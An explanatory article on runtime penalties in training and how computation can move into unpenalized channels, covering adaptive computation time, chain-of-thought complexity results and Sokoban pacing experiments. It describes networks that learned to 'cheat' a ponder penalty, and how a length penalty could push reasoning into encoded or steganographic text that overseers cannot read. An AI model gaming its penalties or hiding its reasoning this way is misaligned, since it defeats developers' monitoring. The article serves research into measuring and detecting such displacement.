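# Runtime penalties and displaced computation: how to tell whether thinking was reduced or moved

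## What runtime penalties charge for and why computation can move

A runtime penalty is a term in a training objective that lowers a system's score as it uses more of some counted kind of computation. For example, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and subtracted 0.1 points for every move. The trained agent still sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually early in a level. According to the researchers, the circles give the network more time to plan, because every move comes with another round of internal computation.

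Developers also penalize computation in other places. Some penalties count the internal updates a network makes before it gives an output, and others count the text a language model writes while it reasons. Each penalty applies only to what it counts. Training under such a penalty can reduce computation, but it can also favour a system that does the same work where the penalty is absent or smaller. A channel is any place where a system can do or store computation. Displacement is a fall in computation in a penalized channel, together with a rise in another that fully or partly offsets it.

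### Passes, updates and tokens

A neural network turns an input into an output by sending it through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the previous layer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Developers fix the number of layers when they build the network, so a forward pass takes the same number of successive steps for easy and hard inputs.

A recurrent network can perform more successive steps of computation because it applies the same layers repeatedly, each time updating an internal state, which is a set of numbers. The Sokoban agent applies its three layers three times per move, which amounts to nine layers of computation before each action. Moving in a circle of four moves adds another thirty-six layers.

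Most current language models are transformers, which have no such internal loop. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using one forward pass for each. The model then adds the new token to its input and runs again, so later passes can build on the text from earlier passes. According to He, Fan and colleagues (2026) in *Ceiling of a Task*, a longer prompt makes a pass wider, with more text to process in parallel, but only generated tokens make the computation deeper. A model that writes 500 tokens runs 500 passes in sequence. Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before or within its answer. Many models have a marked part of the response for it, called the thinking block.

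Whether depth matters depends on the task. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, use Sudoku to explain why. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, so the work is parallel and ten people could share it and finish sooner. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on the others, so the work is serial and nine of the ten people would have to wait. Many easy puzzles may still take as much total work as one hard puzzle.

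Written reasoning lets a transformer carry out serial steps that don't fit in a single pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems (2024)* shows formally that, without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that very shallow circuits of logic gates can solve. With T steps of chain of thought, it can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can solve. This result describes what a transformer could do with suitable weights, and a trained model may fall well short of it.

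He and colleagues prove a limit in the other direction, which holds however developers trained the model. If an experimenter replaces the chain with something that does not depend on its content, the model can be no more accurate than the best shallow circuit for the task. Their small transformers tracked the result of a long series of permutations perfectly with a chain, and fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Open reasoning models lost between 0.52 and 0.82 in accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, but nobody knows the best accuracy a single pass could reach on those problems.

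These results restrict where displaced work can go. In an ordinary transformer, a long serial computation cannot simply move from the written text into one forward pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on how much serial work a model can do between two readable points. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is 11,662 elementary operations in a row at its maximum input length, and it grows only slowly as the text gets longer. In a recurrent network, the bound grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If a model can repeatedly read and rewrite a memory that people cannot interpret, the size of the model and the length of its text no longer set any bound. Developers can therefore lose this restriction by changing the architecture.

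### A price and a hard cap

Most runtime penalties have the same general form:

score = reward − price × counted computation

A hard cap sets a fixed limit on computation. Below the cap, extra computation incurs no penalty, and above it no more is allowed, however large the benefit. A runtime penalty applies from the first unit of computation, on easy and hard problems alike, but it lets a system use more wherever the gain exceeds the penalty. In Sokoban, a small gain can be enough. Finishing a level earns 10 points and a four-move circle loses 0.4, so, counting only the finishing bonus, the circle is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points.

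Suppose a system can do the same work in either of two channels, but the penalty counts only one of them. For example, a length penalty, which penalizes a language model for the tokens it writes, might count the thinking block but not the answer. Each unit of work that moves to the uncounted channel then raises the score by the penalty that work would have incurred, as long as the reward stays the same. Training reinforces whatever scores higher, so work can move without anyone designing this outcome or the model intending to evade the penalty. But this can happen only if the uncounted channel can carry the work and training comes across a version of the system that uses it.

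Showing that a channel can carry computation therefore doesn't show that a penalty moved computation into it. The pacing agent incurred the full penalty for every move in its circles, so the penalty on moves can hardly have pushed its planning there. The more likely cause is a cap, since the architecture allows only nine layers of computation per move and the agent can get more only by moving. To show that a penalty displaced computation, an experimenter has to compare systems trained with and without the penalty, or with penalties of several sizes, and measure both channels.

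### Adaptive computation time and the ponder cost

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) works out a penalty on internal updates in detail. Its networks can run a different number of updates at each position of an input sequence. After each update, an extra output called the halting unit gives a number between 0 and 1. The network adds these numbers and stops once the total reaches 0.99.

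Let N(t) be the number of updates at position t. The remainder R(t) is 1 minus the sum of the halting values before the last update. If the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the running totals are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2, so the network stops after three updates, with N = 3 and R = 0.2. Its output is an average of the three intermediate outputs, with weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The ponder cost P adds up N + R over all positions, and training minimizes the ordinary loss (the measure of error) plus a weighted ponder cost:

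P = Σ [N(t) + R(t)]

total loss = task loss + τP

The position in the example contributes 3.2 to P. P includes the remainder R because N jumps from one whole number to the next, and gradient descent, which improves a network through small adjustments, needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Graves therefore treats N as constant and lets training shrink R, which raises the early halting values until the network needs one fewer update.

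The weight τ sets the penalty for each update, in units of error. Graves found that behaviour was quite sensitive to τ and that there was no obvious way to choose a good value. He also capped the number of updates, at 100 per position in most experiments, but the trained networks used far fewer, and the cap served mainly as a safeguard early in training.

The ponder cost does not measure how much a single update accomplishes, so a network can reduce its penalty by handling a larger piece of the problem in each update. The penalty also includes at least one update at every position, whatever the network does there, so useful work done within that compulsory update adds nothing to it. A network could carry unfinished work forward in its state and complete it during the compulsory updates at later positions. Its penalty would then be smaller than that of a network that used extra updates to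 finish at once. This follows from the formula, but Graves did not test it. In his sorting task, pondering did increase near the end of the input, but it took the form of additional updates, which the penalty counts in full, and a network can hardly sort numbers before it has received them.

A footnote in the same paper describes a clearer failure. Graves also tried penalising the expected number of updates, treating each halting value as a probability of stopping. He says the networks learned to "cheat" by setting the first halting value just below the threshold, holding the following values at zero, and stopping only later. If the first value is 0.98 and the network stops at the tenth update, the expected number of updates is about 1.2 (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10), although the network runs ten. The late outputs had very little weight in the average, but the networks made them so large that they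 dominated it anyway. Graves gives no figures for this, but it is good evidence that the penalty itself shaped the behaviour, since the arrangement has no evident use except to reduce the penalty.

*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) changed both the halting rule and the penalty. At each step, the network gives a probability of stopping, given that it has not already stopped, and its answer comes from the single step at which it stops. Training weights the error at each step by the probability of stopping there, so a good answer at a very unlikely step does little to reduce the loss. Instead of penalizing each step directly, the loss penalizes the distance between the network's distribution of stopping times and a target distribution with a chosen average. The designer therefore sets an expected number of steps, which is easier to interpret than τ.

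On a parity task (deciding whether an input contains an odd number of ones), a network trained with a target average of ten steps settled at about three. The network failed to learn the task only when the target was roughly one step. When the researchers tested it on inputs longer than those in training, it increased its computation to about five steps and stayed almost perfectly accurate.

### Why alignment researchers wanted a price on time

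Runtime penalties are usually meant to save computation, but there is also a safety argument for them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses the risks of mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves run a search, comparing possible plans or outputs against an internal objective. The danger is that this objective may match the training objective on the training data but differ from it on other inputs.

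Their argument starts from the observation that the work of finding good actions can happen at two times. Training can do it in advance and store the results in the weights as ready-made rules, or the trained network can do it afresh for each problem. A simple model in the paper compares the two. Let training have a total of P bits of optimization power to spend, and let there be K kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Finding a network that can do x bits of search at runtime uses up f(x) of the total. Each situation then receives

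(P − f(x)) / K + x

Training has to divide its remaining effort among all K situations, while a network that searches at runtime can apply all of its x bits to the current situation. As K grows, runtime search becomes the better use of effort.

A penalty on time has the opposite effect, because it penalizes search at runtime. Hubinger and colleagues expect that training would then precompute more heuristics and delegate less search to the network. This is a safety argument for a speed prior, a bias in training towards solutions that need less computation. They also conjecture, in what they label speculation, that the shallowest circuit for a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. They note that a network that can save and recall information has more time to finish its computations, which weakens any implicit time limit. They call the penalty a "double-edged sword" because a mesa-optimizer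 that did arise under it might save time by pursuing a proxy for the training objective that takes less computation.

### Four things that a penalty can do

When the counted computation falls after a penalty, there are four possible explanations, and a real system may show a mixture of them.

| Outcome | Penalized channel | Other channels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted computation is cut | Falls | No change | Holds |
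| Useful computation is lost | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Computation moves | Falls | Rise | Holds, at least in part |
| Learned shortcuts replace computation | Falls | No change | Holds on familiar problems, may fall on unfamiliar ones |

Graves's experiments contain likely examples of most of these outcomes. On an addition task, his networks reached perfect accuracy at every penalty he tried. Those with the highest penalties used close to one update per digit, about what an efficient method of long addition needs, so the penalty seems to have removed only unnecessary computation. On a task that required chains of logic operations, networks with low penalties made almost no errors. Higher penalties reduced pondering to a single update per position, and the networks then did no better than ones without adaptive computation, which got at least a fifth of the sequences wrong. The hidden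 updates in his footnote are close to the third outcome, except that the work stayed in the same channel and the penalty just did not count it.

The evidence for shortcuts is more tentative. Graves speculates that under higher penalties his networks learned to handle several logic operations as one memorized unit. In support, he notes that the error rates of the heavily penalized networks rose abruptly once a problem contained more than five operations, which may be the longest chain that a network can memorize this way. Liu and colleagues make a similar claim about language models. They interpret other groups' experiments as showing that pretraining gives a model both quick, shallow routines and slower, more general ones, and that a model allowed too little computation at runtime can use only the quick ones, which are brittle.

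Someone who measures only the penalized channel and accuracy on familiar problems cannot tell whether the penalty cut waste, displaced computation, or produced a shortcut. Detecting displacement requires measuring computation in the other channels, and detecting a shortcut requires testing on problems unlike those in training. Not everyone considers a shortcut a failure. Hubinger and colleagues hoped a time penalty would produce one, because the work has gone into the weights during training and the network has less need to search at runtime.

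## Listing the places computation can go and predicting which will be used

A developer setting a runtime penalty first needs to list the channels the system could use for computation, including those the penalty does not count. For each channel, the developer needs to know whether it supplies serial steps, parallel work or storage for results the system will need later. The developer also needs to know who can read each channel, because work that moves out of readable text becomes harder to oversee.

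| Channel | What it supplies | Do common penalties count it? | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of one forward pass | Parallel work and a fixed number of serial steps | No | Nobody directly |
| Internal updates, such as repeated layers | Serial steps and storage | A ponder cost does, a length penalty does not | Nobody directly |
| Environment steps | Serial steps, if the agent carries a state or history forward | A step penalty does | Observers see the actions but not the computation behind them |
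| Thinking block | Serial steps and storage | A length penalty usually does | Developers and monitors, and users if the product shows it |
| Final answer | Serial steps and storage | Only a penalty on all tokens does | Everyone who receives it |
| Tool calls | Serial and parallel work outside the model | A penalty on all tokens counts the text of the call but not the tool's running time | Anyone with the logs |
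| Files and stored notes | Storage | Only while the model is writing them, if at all | Anyone with access, if the notes are in plain language |
| Filler tokens | Parallel work | A length penalty does, if the model writes them in text it covers | Anyone can see the tokens but not the computation |

Encoded reasoning performs useful computation in a form people cannot readily read. It has no row of its own because a model can write it in any of the text channels. Encoding changes how much each token accomplishes and who can follow the reasoning.

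A text channel is not always readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for when text counts as a readable point in a computation. The model must have learned to write there from material people can understand, its vocabulary must not have grown beyond that material, and developers must not have modified it to treat the tokens as another type of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not change the classification, even if an aggressive length penalty makes the text illegible in practice. The standard is useful for comparing architectures before training, but someone judging a length penalty still has to check whether people can follow the text.

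### A simple price model

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, helps to predict which channel a system will use. Let xᵢ be the amount of channel i that the system uses, eᵢ the useful work it gets from each unit, and pᵢ the price of a unit. Training then favours the amounts that maximize

V(Σ eᵢxᵢ) − Σ pᵢxᵢ

V is the reward for a given total of useful work, and each extra unit of work adds less reward than the one before. One unit of work from channel i takes 1/eᵢ units of the channel, so it incurs a penalty of pᵢ/eᵢ. Since the reward depends only on the total, the system does best by filling the channel with the lowest pᵢ/eᵢ first. When that channel reaches its cap, the system moves to the channel with the next lowest pᵢ/eᵢ. It stops when another unit of work would add more penalty than reward.

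Suppose a language model can reason either in its thinking block or in extra text in its answer. The value of W units of useful work is V(W) = 10W − W²/2, so a little more work is worth 10 − W per unit. A hundred thinking tokens supply one unit of work. A hundred extra answer tokens supply only half a unit, because they must also make sense to the user. The answer has room for 800 extra tokens. Every hundred tokens of either kind already lowers the payoff by 1, for instance because long responses sometimes run out of space.

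Without a penalty, each unit of work counts 1 against the model in the thinking block and 2 in the answer. The model does all its reasoning in the thinking block and stops after nine units, when more work is no longer worthwhile. A penalty of 3 for every hundred thinking tokens raises the thinking-block figure from 1 to 4, so the model works in the answer first. It does four units there, which fills the 800 tokens, and then two more in the thinking block.

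| Penalty per hundred tokens | Thinking tokens | Extra answer tokens | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.5 on the thinking block | 850 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 3 on the thinking block | 200 | 800 | 6 |
| 3 on all tokens | 600 | 0 | 6 |

The penalty of 3 on the thinking block cuts thinking by 78 percent, but the total amount of text rises from 900 to 1,000 tokens. Of the seven units of work that leave the thinking block, four reappear in the answer and three are gone. If the same penalty applies to all tokens, the model does the same amount of useful work in 600 tokens. A developer who looked only at the thinking block would still prefer to penalize thinking tokens alone, since that appears to save 700 tokens instead of 300.

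In this example, while the penalty on thinking stays below 1, the thinking block is still the better place to work, so the penalty reduces computation without moving it. A pilot run with a small penalty could therefore show no displacement even though a larger penalty would cause it.

Real systems differ from the model. Training may never reach the arrangement with the lowest penalty. Work in different channels also doesn't add up, because a channel that supplies only parallel work is of little use for a task that needs serial steps. Developers therefore have to estimate eᵢ separately for each kind of task, and complexity theory sets some limits on its value.

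### What kind of work each channel can carry

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) uses two tasks that illustrate the difference between parallel and serial work. In the running sum modulo m, the system adds a series of numbers and reports the remainder after division by m. The order of the numbers makes no difference, so a network can count how often each number occurs and combine the counts. In the A5 task, a ball starts under one of five cups, a series of moves rearranges the cups, and the system must say which cup hides the ball. The answer depends on the order of the moves, which can produce the 60 rearrangements that make up the mathematical group A5.

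A task can depend on the order of its moves without being serial. For some groups of rearrangements, a circuit can split the problem into stages that each come down to counting, and the number of stages stays fixed however many moves there are. A5 is the smallest group without the structure that makes this possible. A circuit can still save time on A5 by combining neighbouring moves in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. He and colleagues illustrate this with eight inputs, which take three rounds instead of seven. But the number of rounds grows with the number of moves, while the number of layers in a transformer is fixed.

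TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their gates can count and their size grows no faster than some power of the input length. The running sum is in TC⁰. Theorists generally believe the A5 task is not, based on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems that circuits can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Nobody has proved that the A5 task is outside TC⁰.

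**Written steps.** Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how a transformer's abilities depend on the number of tokens it may write before answering. For an input of length n:

- With no written steps, it can solve only problems in TC⁰.
- With about log n steps, it gains little, and the researchers know of no concrete reasoning problem where so few steps would help.
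- With about n steps, it can track any process that has a fixed, finite set of states, including the ball under the cups.
- With a number of steps that grows as a power of n, it can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time.

The positive results come from a construction in which each written token carries out one step of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer.

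These theorems assume that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows logarithmically with the length of the text. The positive results, but not the limits, also assume that each attention head spreads its attention evenly over the positions it selects, that no token attends to itself, and that every layer can normalize a chosen part of its input.

**Filler tokens.** A filler token is the same whatever the model has computed so far, so it cannot carry a result back to the first layer. It does give the model another position at which to compute in parallel. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ when the number of filler tokens can grow as any fixed power of the input length n. In the proof, each filler token checks one combination of input positions, so a question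 about three positions takes about n³ tokens, all checked in parallel. The theorem assumes logarithmic precision, attention that goes only to the highest-scoring positions and averages over ties, and layers that can normalize part of their input.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, use a different construction, with a filler token for each gate and each wire of a circuit. Two transformer layers carry out one layer of the circuit, and the size of each token's internal representation grows with the logarithm of n. With enough filler, these transformers can again compute everything in TC⁰ if their precision is logarithmic, but only AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits lack counting gates, if it is constant.

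London and Kanade also prove that filler lets constant-precision transformers solve more problems, because without it they cannot solve every problem in AC⁰. The proof allows unrelated weights for each input length. If one simple procedure must generate all the weights, they prove this advantage only for networks of a given depth and with much more filler.

Precision matters for the running sum. Circuits without counting gates cannot determine whether a long input contains an odd number of ones, which is the running sum modulo 2. A transformer with constant precision would therefore need serial steps for this task too, and no realistic amount of filler would replace them. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found that the results on filler depend on precision and depth, but not on the type of attention or the size of the internal representation,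 as long as each position has enough bits to mark its place in the text.

These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. On shorter inputs, a single pass may be enough even for a serial task. He and colleagues measured how many A5 rearrangements small transformers could follow without a chain of thought. Networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers stayed correct for about 8, 30 and 110 moves, respectively. To study how serial work is displaced, an experimenter should use sequences longer than the model can track in one pass. The no-CoT baseline, the model's accuracy when it must answer at once, helps locate that limit.

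Training may also fail to find a solution that the theory allows. For another group of 60 rearrangements, a shallow circuit can always give the right answer, but He and colleagues' networks without a chain reached only 25 percent accuracy on long sequences. On A5, networks that learned to write down only some of the intermediate results did no better than chance. Four-layer networks had combined about 30 moves in one pass, so a lack of depth cannot explain this failure when the gaps between written results are short. Difficulty in training is more likely. A chain long enough in principle may therefore be too short for a particular training method.

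**Internal updates.** Besides recurrent networks, Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss models that pass on a list of numbers in place of each reasoning token. If people cannot interpret those numbers, the whole chain becomes one long unread computation. Text diffusion models, which refine a stretch of text over several steps, are less clear-cut. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on unread serial work in one such model at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret what passes between the steps, and at 1.1 times if they can.

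Sheffield and colleagues find that unread serial depth in open-weight models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. These models therefore have limited room to move computation into internal updates.

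### When reward alone teaches an agent to think

A channel helps an agent only if the agent learns to use it. This learning is especially puzzling when a thinking action leaves the world unchanged and earns no reward of its own. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) studies when such actions emerge from model-free reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward without using a model of the world to plan ahead.

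In their formal model, the agent has a thought state τ in addition to the state of the environment, s. An ordinary action can change s and earn a reward. A thought action changes only τ, earns nothing and takes one time step. Future rewards shrink by a factor γ with every step, so thinking has an implicit price even without a runtime penalty. When learning updates the agent's policy, it selects a thought action only if

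γ × v(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every ordinary action a

Here v(s, τ′) is the return the agent can expect from the same situation in the new thought state τ′, and q(s, τ, a) is the return from taking action a now. Suppose γ is 0.9, the best ordinary action is worth 0.50, and the new thought state is worth 0.60. Thinking is then worth 0.54, so learning favours it. If the agent needed two thought actions to reach that state, thinking would be worth only 0.486 and the agent would act at once. A penalty of 0.05 on a single thought would also prevent thinking, since 0.54 − 0.05 is 0.49.

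The condition requires the agent to behave better in some thought states than in others before it has learned to think. In this model, thinking selects abilities that the agent already has. Hanna and Corrado looked for the same precondition in language models by asking 11 of them to add five four-digit numbers, with and without the partial sums written out in the prompt. Without the partial sums, no model got more than about 7 percent right, although addition is a parallel task in theory. Every model did better with them, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rose from 5 to 96 percent. But the researchers supplied the sums, so the test measures how much a good thought state helps, and a model that had to produce its own partial sums might gain less.

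Hanna and Corrado also prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action, because the agent could skip the thinking, act the same way, and collect the reward sooner. In their example, an agent in a corridor starts with a bad policy in one thought state and a good policy in the other. After one round of improvement, it switches thought state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it thinks only when it is far from the goal, and after ten it no longer thinks at all. The right actions are now part of the policy, much like the precomputed rules in Hubinger and colleagues' argument.

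Thinking can therefore decline during training even without a penalty. Hanna and Corrado observed a partial decline in a small grid world. They first trained an agent to walk to one of two corners depending on a signal, then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. The agent could produce the signals itself, and these thought actions fell from about 30 percent of its actions early on to about 15 percent later. A decline in thinking under a runtime penalty may also be partly due to ordinary learning, and a training run without the penalty would show whether it is.

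The researchers also trained agents that could not produce the signals. These agents also began to learn the task, but much more slowly. They could apparently learn it because ordinary moves could trigger the same behaviour as the signals. After two or three moves down, for example, an agent tended to continue to the bottom corner. Movement can thus serve some of the same functions as thought actions, though this does not show that removing the signals shifted computation into movement.

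The theory assumes that each thought action has a predictable result, that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, that the agent can always reach some positive reward, and that no rewards are negative. If all rewards were negative, an agent could benefit from thinking forever to postpone them. Step penalties are negative rewards, so if they exempt thinking or waiting, the agent may stall for reasons unrelated to computation.

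The result about optimal policies also requires an agent that can store the right action for every situation, but real networks have limited capacity. Hanna and Corrado suggest this limit could make thinking more useful, but leave the question to future work.

### What each type of penalty favours

When a penalty applies to the thinking block, serial work is most likely to move to the answer. Answer tokens feed into later passes just as thinking tokens do, and language models can already write worked solutions, so this shift requires little new learning. Longer answers are evidence of displacement only if the additional steps appear before the result, because an explanation written afterwards cannot have helped to produce it. Serial work could also move to code comments, tool calls or stored notes if the penalty does not count them. It is unlikely to move to filler, even if filler is not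 penalized.

A penalty on all tokens removes the advantage of moving work from the thinking block to the answer. It also discourages filler, because a dot is penalized as much as a token that records a result but can do less. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) argues that if a later step depends on the result of an earlier one, the model cannot carry out both at the same time across a row of dots and would have to discover a parallel method instead.

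A penalty on all tokens also discourages disguised reasoning. Schulz and colleagues distinguish encoded reasoning, which isn't made to look innocent, from steganographic reasoning, in which a model computes inside text that appears to be about something else. Steganographic reasoning requires cover text, so if a plain reasoning step takes 5 tokens and a disguised one takes 20, the disguised step incurs four times the penalty. This deterrent disappears when the task already calls for a long answer, since the model can then use text it would have written anyway.

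A penalty on all tokens does not discourage undisguised encoded reasoning, and may encourage it. A private abbreviation that replaces a sentence does the same work in fewer tokens, which lowers its pᵢ/eᵢ. Ordinary note-taking and leaving out polite phrases lower it in the same way. People's ability to read the text has no effect on the score, so the price model cannot predict whether the text will become terse or illegible.

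A step penalty favours more work per step. An agent that can choose its number of internal updates would do more updates before each action. A language model penalised for each tool call could reason for longer between calls or combine several operations in one script. The step count would then fall while total computation stayed the same or rose. The Sokoban agent has a fixed number of updates per move, so it can do more per move only by using those updates better.

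Serial tasks are the best test of these predictions. If a penalty empties the thinking block and accuracy on running sums holds, the model may be computing the sums in one pass. But if accuracy also holds on A5 sequences too long for one pass, the serial steps must still be happening somewhere, and the experimenter can look for them in the answer, the tools and the files. The no-CoT baseline should come from the penalized model, since training under the penalty may have improved what that model can do in one pass.

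## Checking whether an agent stalls to think: the Sokoban experiments

An agent that walks in circles despite a penalty on moves may be using the time to compute, or it may be failing to make progress. Sokoban is a good setting for finding out which, because the agent's network is small enough for researchers to read part of its plan. They can also give it extra time without penalty or change the penalty for waiting.

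### The game, the rewards and the network

In Sokoban, one early mistake can make a level impossible to finish, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the agent pushes a box one square to the right, then blocks the way for a second box while moving a third. When the researchers gave the agent more time before its first move, it placed the boxes in an order that left room for all of them.

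Each level is a 10-by-10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The agent gains 10 points for finishing and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 0.1 points for every step and 1 for each box it pushes off a target. In tests, an attempt ends after 120 steps.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network design, called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. These experiments use DRC(3,3), which has three recurrent layers and applies them three times per step. Each pass through the layers counts as one internal update. The copy that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has 1.29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than a modern language model.

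Each layer stores its state in grids with one number for each square of the board. An update mostly combines information from neighbouring squares, so working out a long route takes several updates. The state carries over from one step to the next, which lets the network continue an unfinished plan.

The agent gets a fixed number of updates per step, so it can get more only by taking more steps, each of which incurs the full penalty. Pacing means moving in a cycle to get these extra updates.

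Guez and colleagues also created the levels, in three grades of difficulty. Unfiltered levels come straight from a level generator. Medium levels are ones a weaker agent failed to solve in ten attempts, and hard levels are ones a stronger agent failed to solve in ten. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their agent on 900,000 unfiltered levels but tested it mostly on medium and hard ones.

### What free time does for the agent

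Guez and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to plan without a model of the game. They reasoned that an agent that plans should do better with more time, so they forced trained agents to wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. In a test of five networks on the same 5,000 levels, the agents solved about 5 percent more medium levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose state was not laid out like the board, did not improve.

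Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment with what they call thinking steps, in which the agent receives the same observation again and its chosen action is not carried out. Six thinking steps at the start raised the share of medium levels solved by 4.7 percentage points, from about 77 to 81 percent. The agent newly solved 6.9 percent of the levels but failed 2.2 percent that it had solved before. On half of all levels, it solved the puzzle with the same score with and without the thinking steps. The success rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

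The extra time seems to help mainly by preventing hasty pushes. On the levels that the agent could solve only with six thinking steps, without those steps it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The benefit of extra time appeared within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. On hard levels it grew a little more and then levelled off, but on medium levels it slowly shrank. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network learned when it needed to think. Hanna and Corrado's theory suggests another explanation, that training gradually builds the right actions into the policy, so there is less left to work out.

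In all of these tests, the experimenters made the agent wait and didn't penalize it for waiting, so the results don't show that the agent takes extra steps to compute when it isn't forced to.

### Four tests of the cycles

Taufeeque and colleagues define a cycle as a series of steps that starts and ends in the same game state. They found 13,702 cycles on medium levels, after merging overlapping ones. A cycle could be pacing or an accident, and the two explanations lead to different predictions.

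| Test | If cycles give the network time to plan | If cycles are accidents |
|---|---|---|
| When do cycles start? | Early, before pushes that the agent cannot undo | At any time |
| How good is the plan? | Poor at the start of a cycle, and improving during it | About the same as at other steps |
| What happens if the agent gets free time? | Most cycles disappear | Cycles continue |
| What happens if waiting becomes cheaper than moving? | The agent waits instead of circling | Cycles continue |

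Most cycles start in the first five steps of a level. This fits the planning explanation but is weak evidence on its own, because an agent may also make more aimless moves before it has settled on a route.

The researchers used probes to read the network's plan and measure its quality. Probes are simple linear models that predict something about the game from the network's internal state. For every square, the main probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does. The researchers scored these predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted pushes that happen with the share of actual pushes that the probe predicted. A perfect score is 100 percent.

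A probe might pick up information that the network never uses. The researchers checked for this by editing the network's state so that the probe predicted a different direction for a box. The agent then pushed the box in the new direction in 49 percent of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions and excluded pushes that would obviously have trapped the box, at least one edit worked in 82.5 percent of cases. The probe therefore picks up information that helps determine what the agent does.

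On hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51.1 percent at the start of a cycle, compared with 68.1 percent at the same point in other episodes where the agent was not in a cycle. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. The plan also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37. On medium levels, the F1 score rose by 1.40 points per step during cycles and 0.84 outside them.

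The low scores at the start of cycles are more convincing than the faster improvement during them. The researchers matched the steps by time but not by plan quality, and a poor plan has more room to improve than a good one, so some of the faster improvement may come from the lower starting point. The F1 score compares the plan with what the agent later does, so it measures how settled the plan is, and an agent with a settled but bad plan would get a high score. Some cycles also improve the plan no faster than ordinary moves do.

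A substitution test supplies computation by another route to see whether suspected stalling disappears. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level, about 75 percent of the cycles in its first five steps disappeared.

In a more targeted version, whenever the agent was about to start a cycle of, for example, four steps, they made it take four thinking steps instead. In at least 60 percent of levels, the agent then spent at least 30 steps on the same path it would have followed after the cycle. The median solution to an unfiltered training level is 30 steps long, so the match often covers as many steps as a whole solution. This is strong evidence that the agent's later behaviour depends on the network's updates during a cycle, and hardly at all on the movement.

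The substitution test shows that most cycles happen when the network has had too little computation, but it cannot show that training reinforced the cycles because they supply more. A cycle may just be a side effect of an unsettled plan. In a level that the researchers built with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps to the right, came back, and went left. Thinking steps could prevent a detour like that as well, because the network would have time to settle on a route before it moved.

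About a quarter of the early cycles remained after six thinking steps, either because they were accidents or because six steps were too few. The same uncertainty applies to DRC(1,1), a smaller network with one layer that runs once per step. It also circles early in levels, and about 60 percent of its cycles disappear when it gets thinking steps. The researchers conclude that more of its cycles are accidental. But each of its thinking steps supplies one layer of computation instead of nine, so it may also have needed more steps.

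Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet that has no memory and computes its plan from scratch at every step. Circling cannot give it more time to plan, so the number of cycles it makes would be a useful baseline for how often an agent circles for other reasons.

The original agent could gain time only by moving. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that could also take a NOOP, an action that does nothing but let time pass. The penalty for a move was still 0.1, while the penalty for a NOOP was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. They trained three networks at each NOOP penalty, for 800 million steps each.

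The smaller the penalty for a NOOP, the more often the agents used it. The total number of steps in cycles, including NOOPs, stayed roughly constant or fell slightly, so the agents were replacing circling with waiting. The researchers excluded everything after the last box an agent placed, because an agent that has made a level unsolvable circles until time runs out, and NOOPs would let it pass that time with the smallest penalty.

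This test addresses the question that substitution leaves open. An undecided agent might walk back and forth by accident, but a NOOP doesn't change the board, so only the computation done during that step can make up for its penalty. An agent that gained nothing from the extra time would be unlikely to learn to wait.
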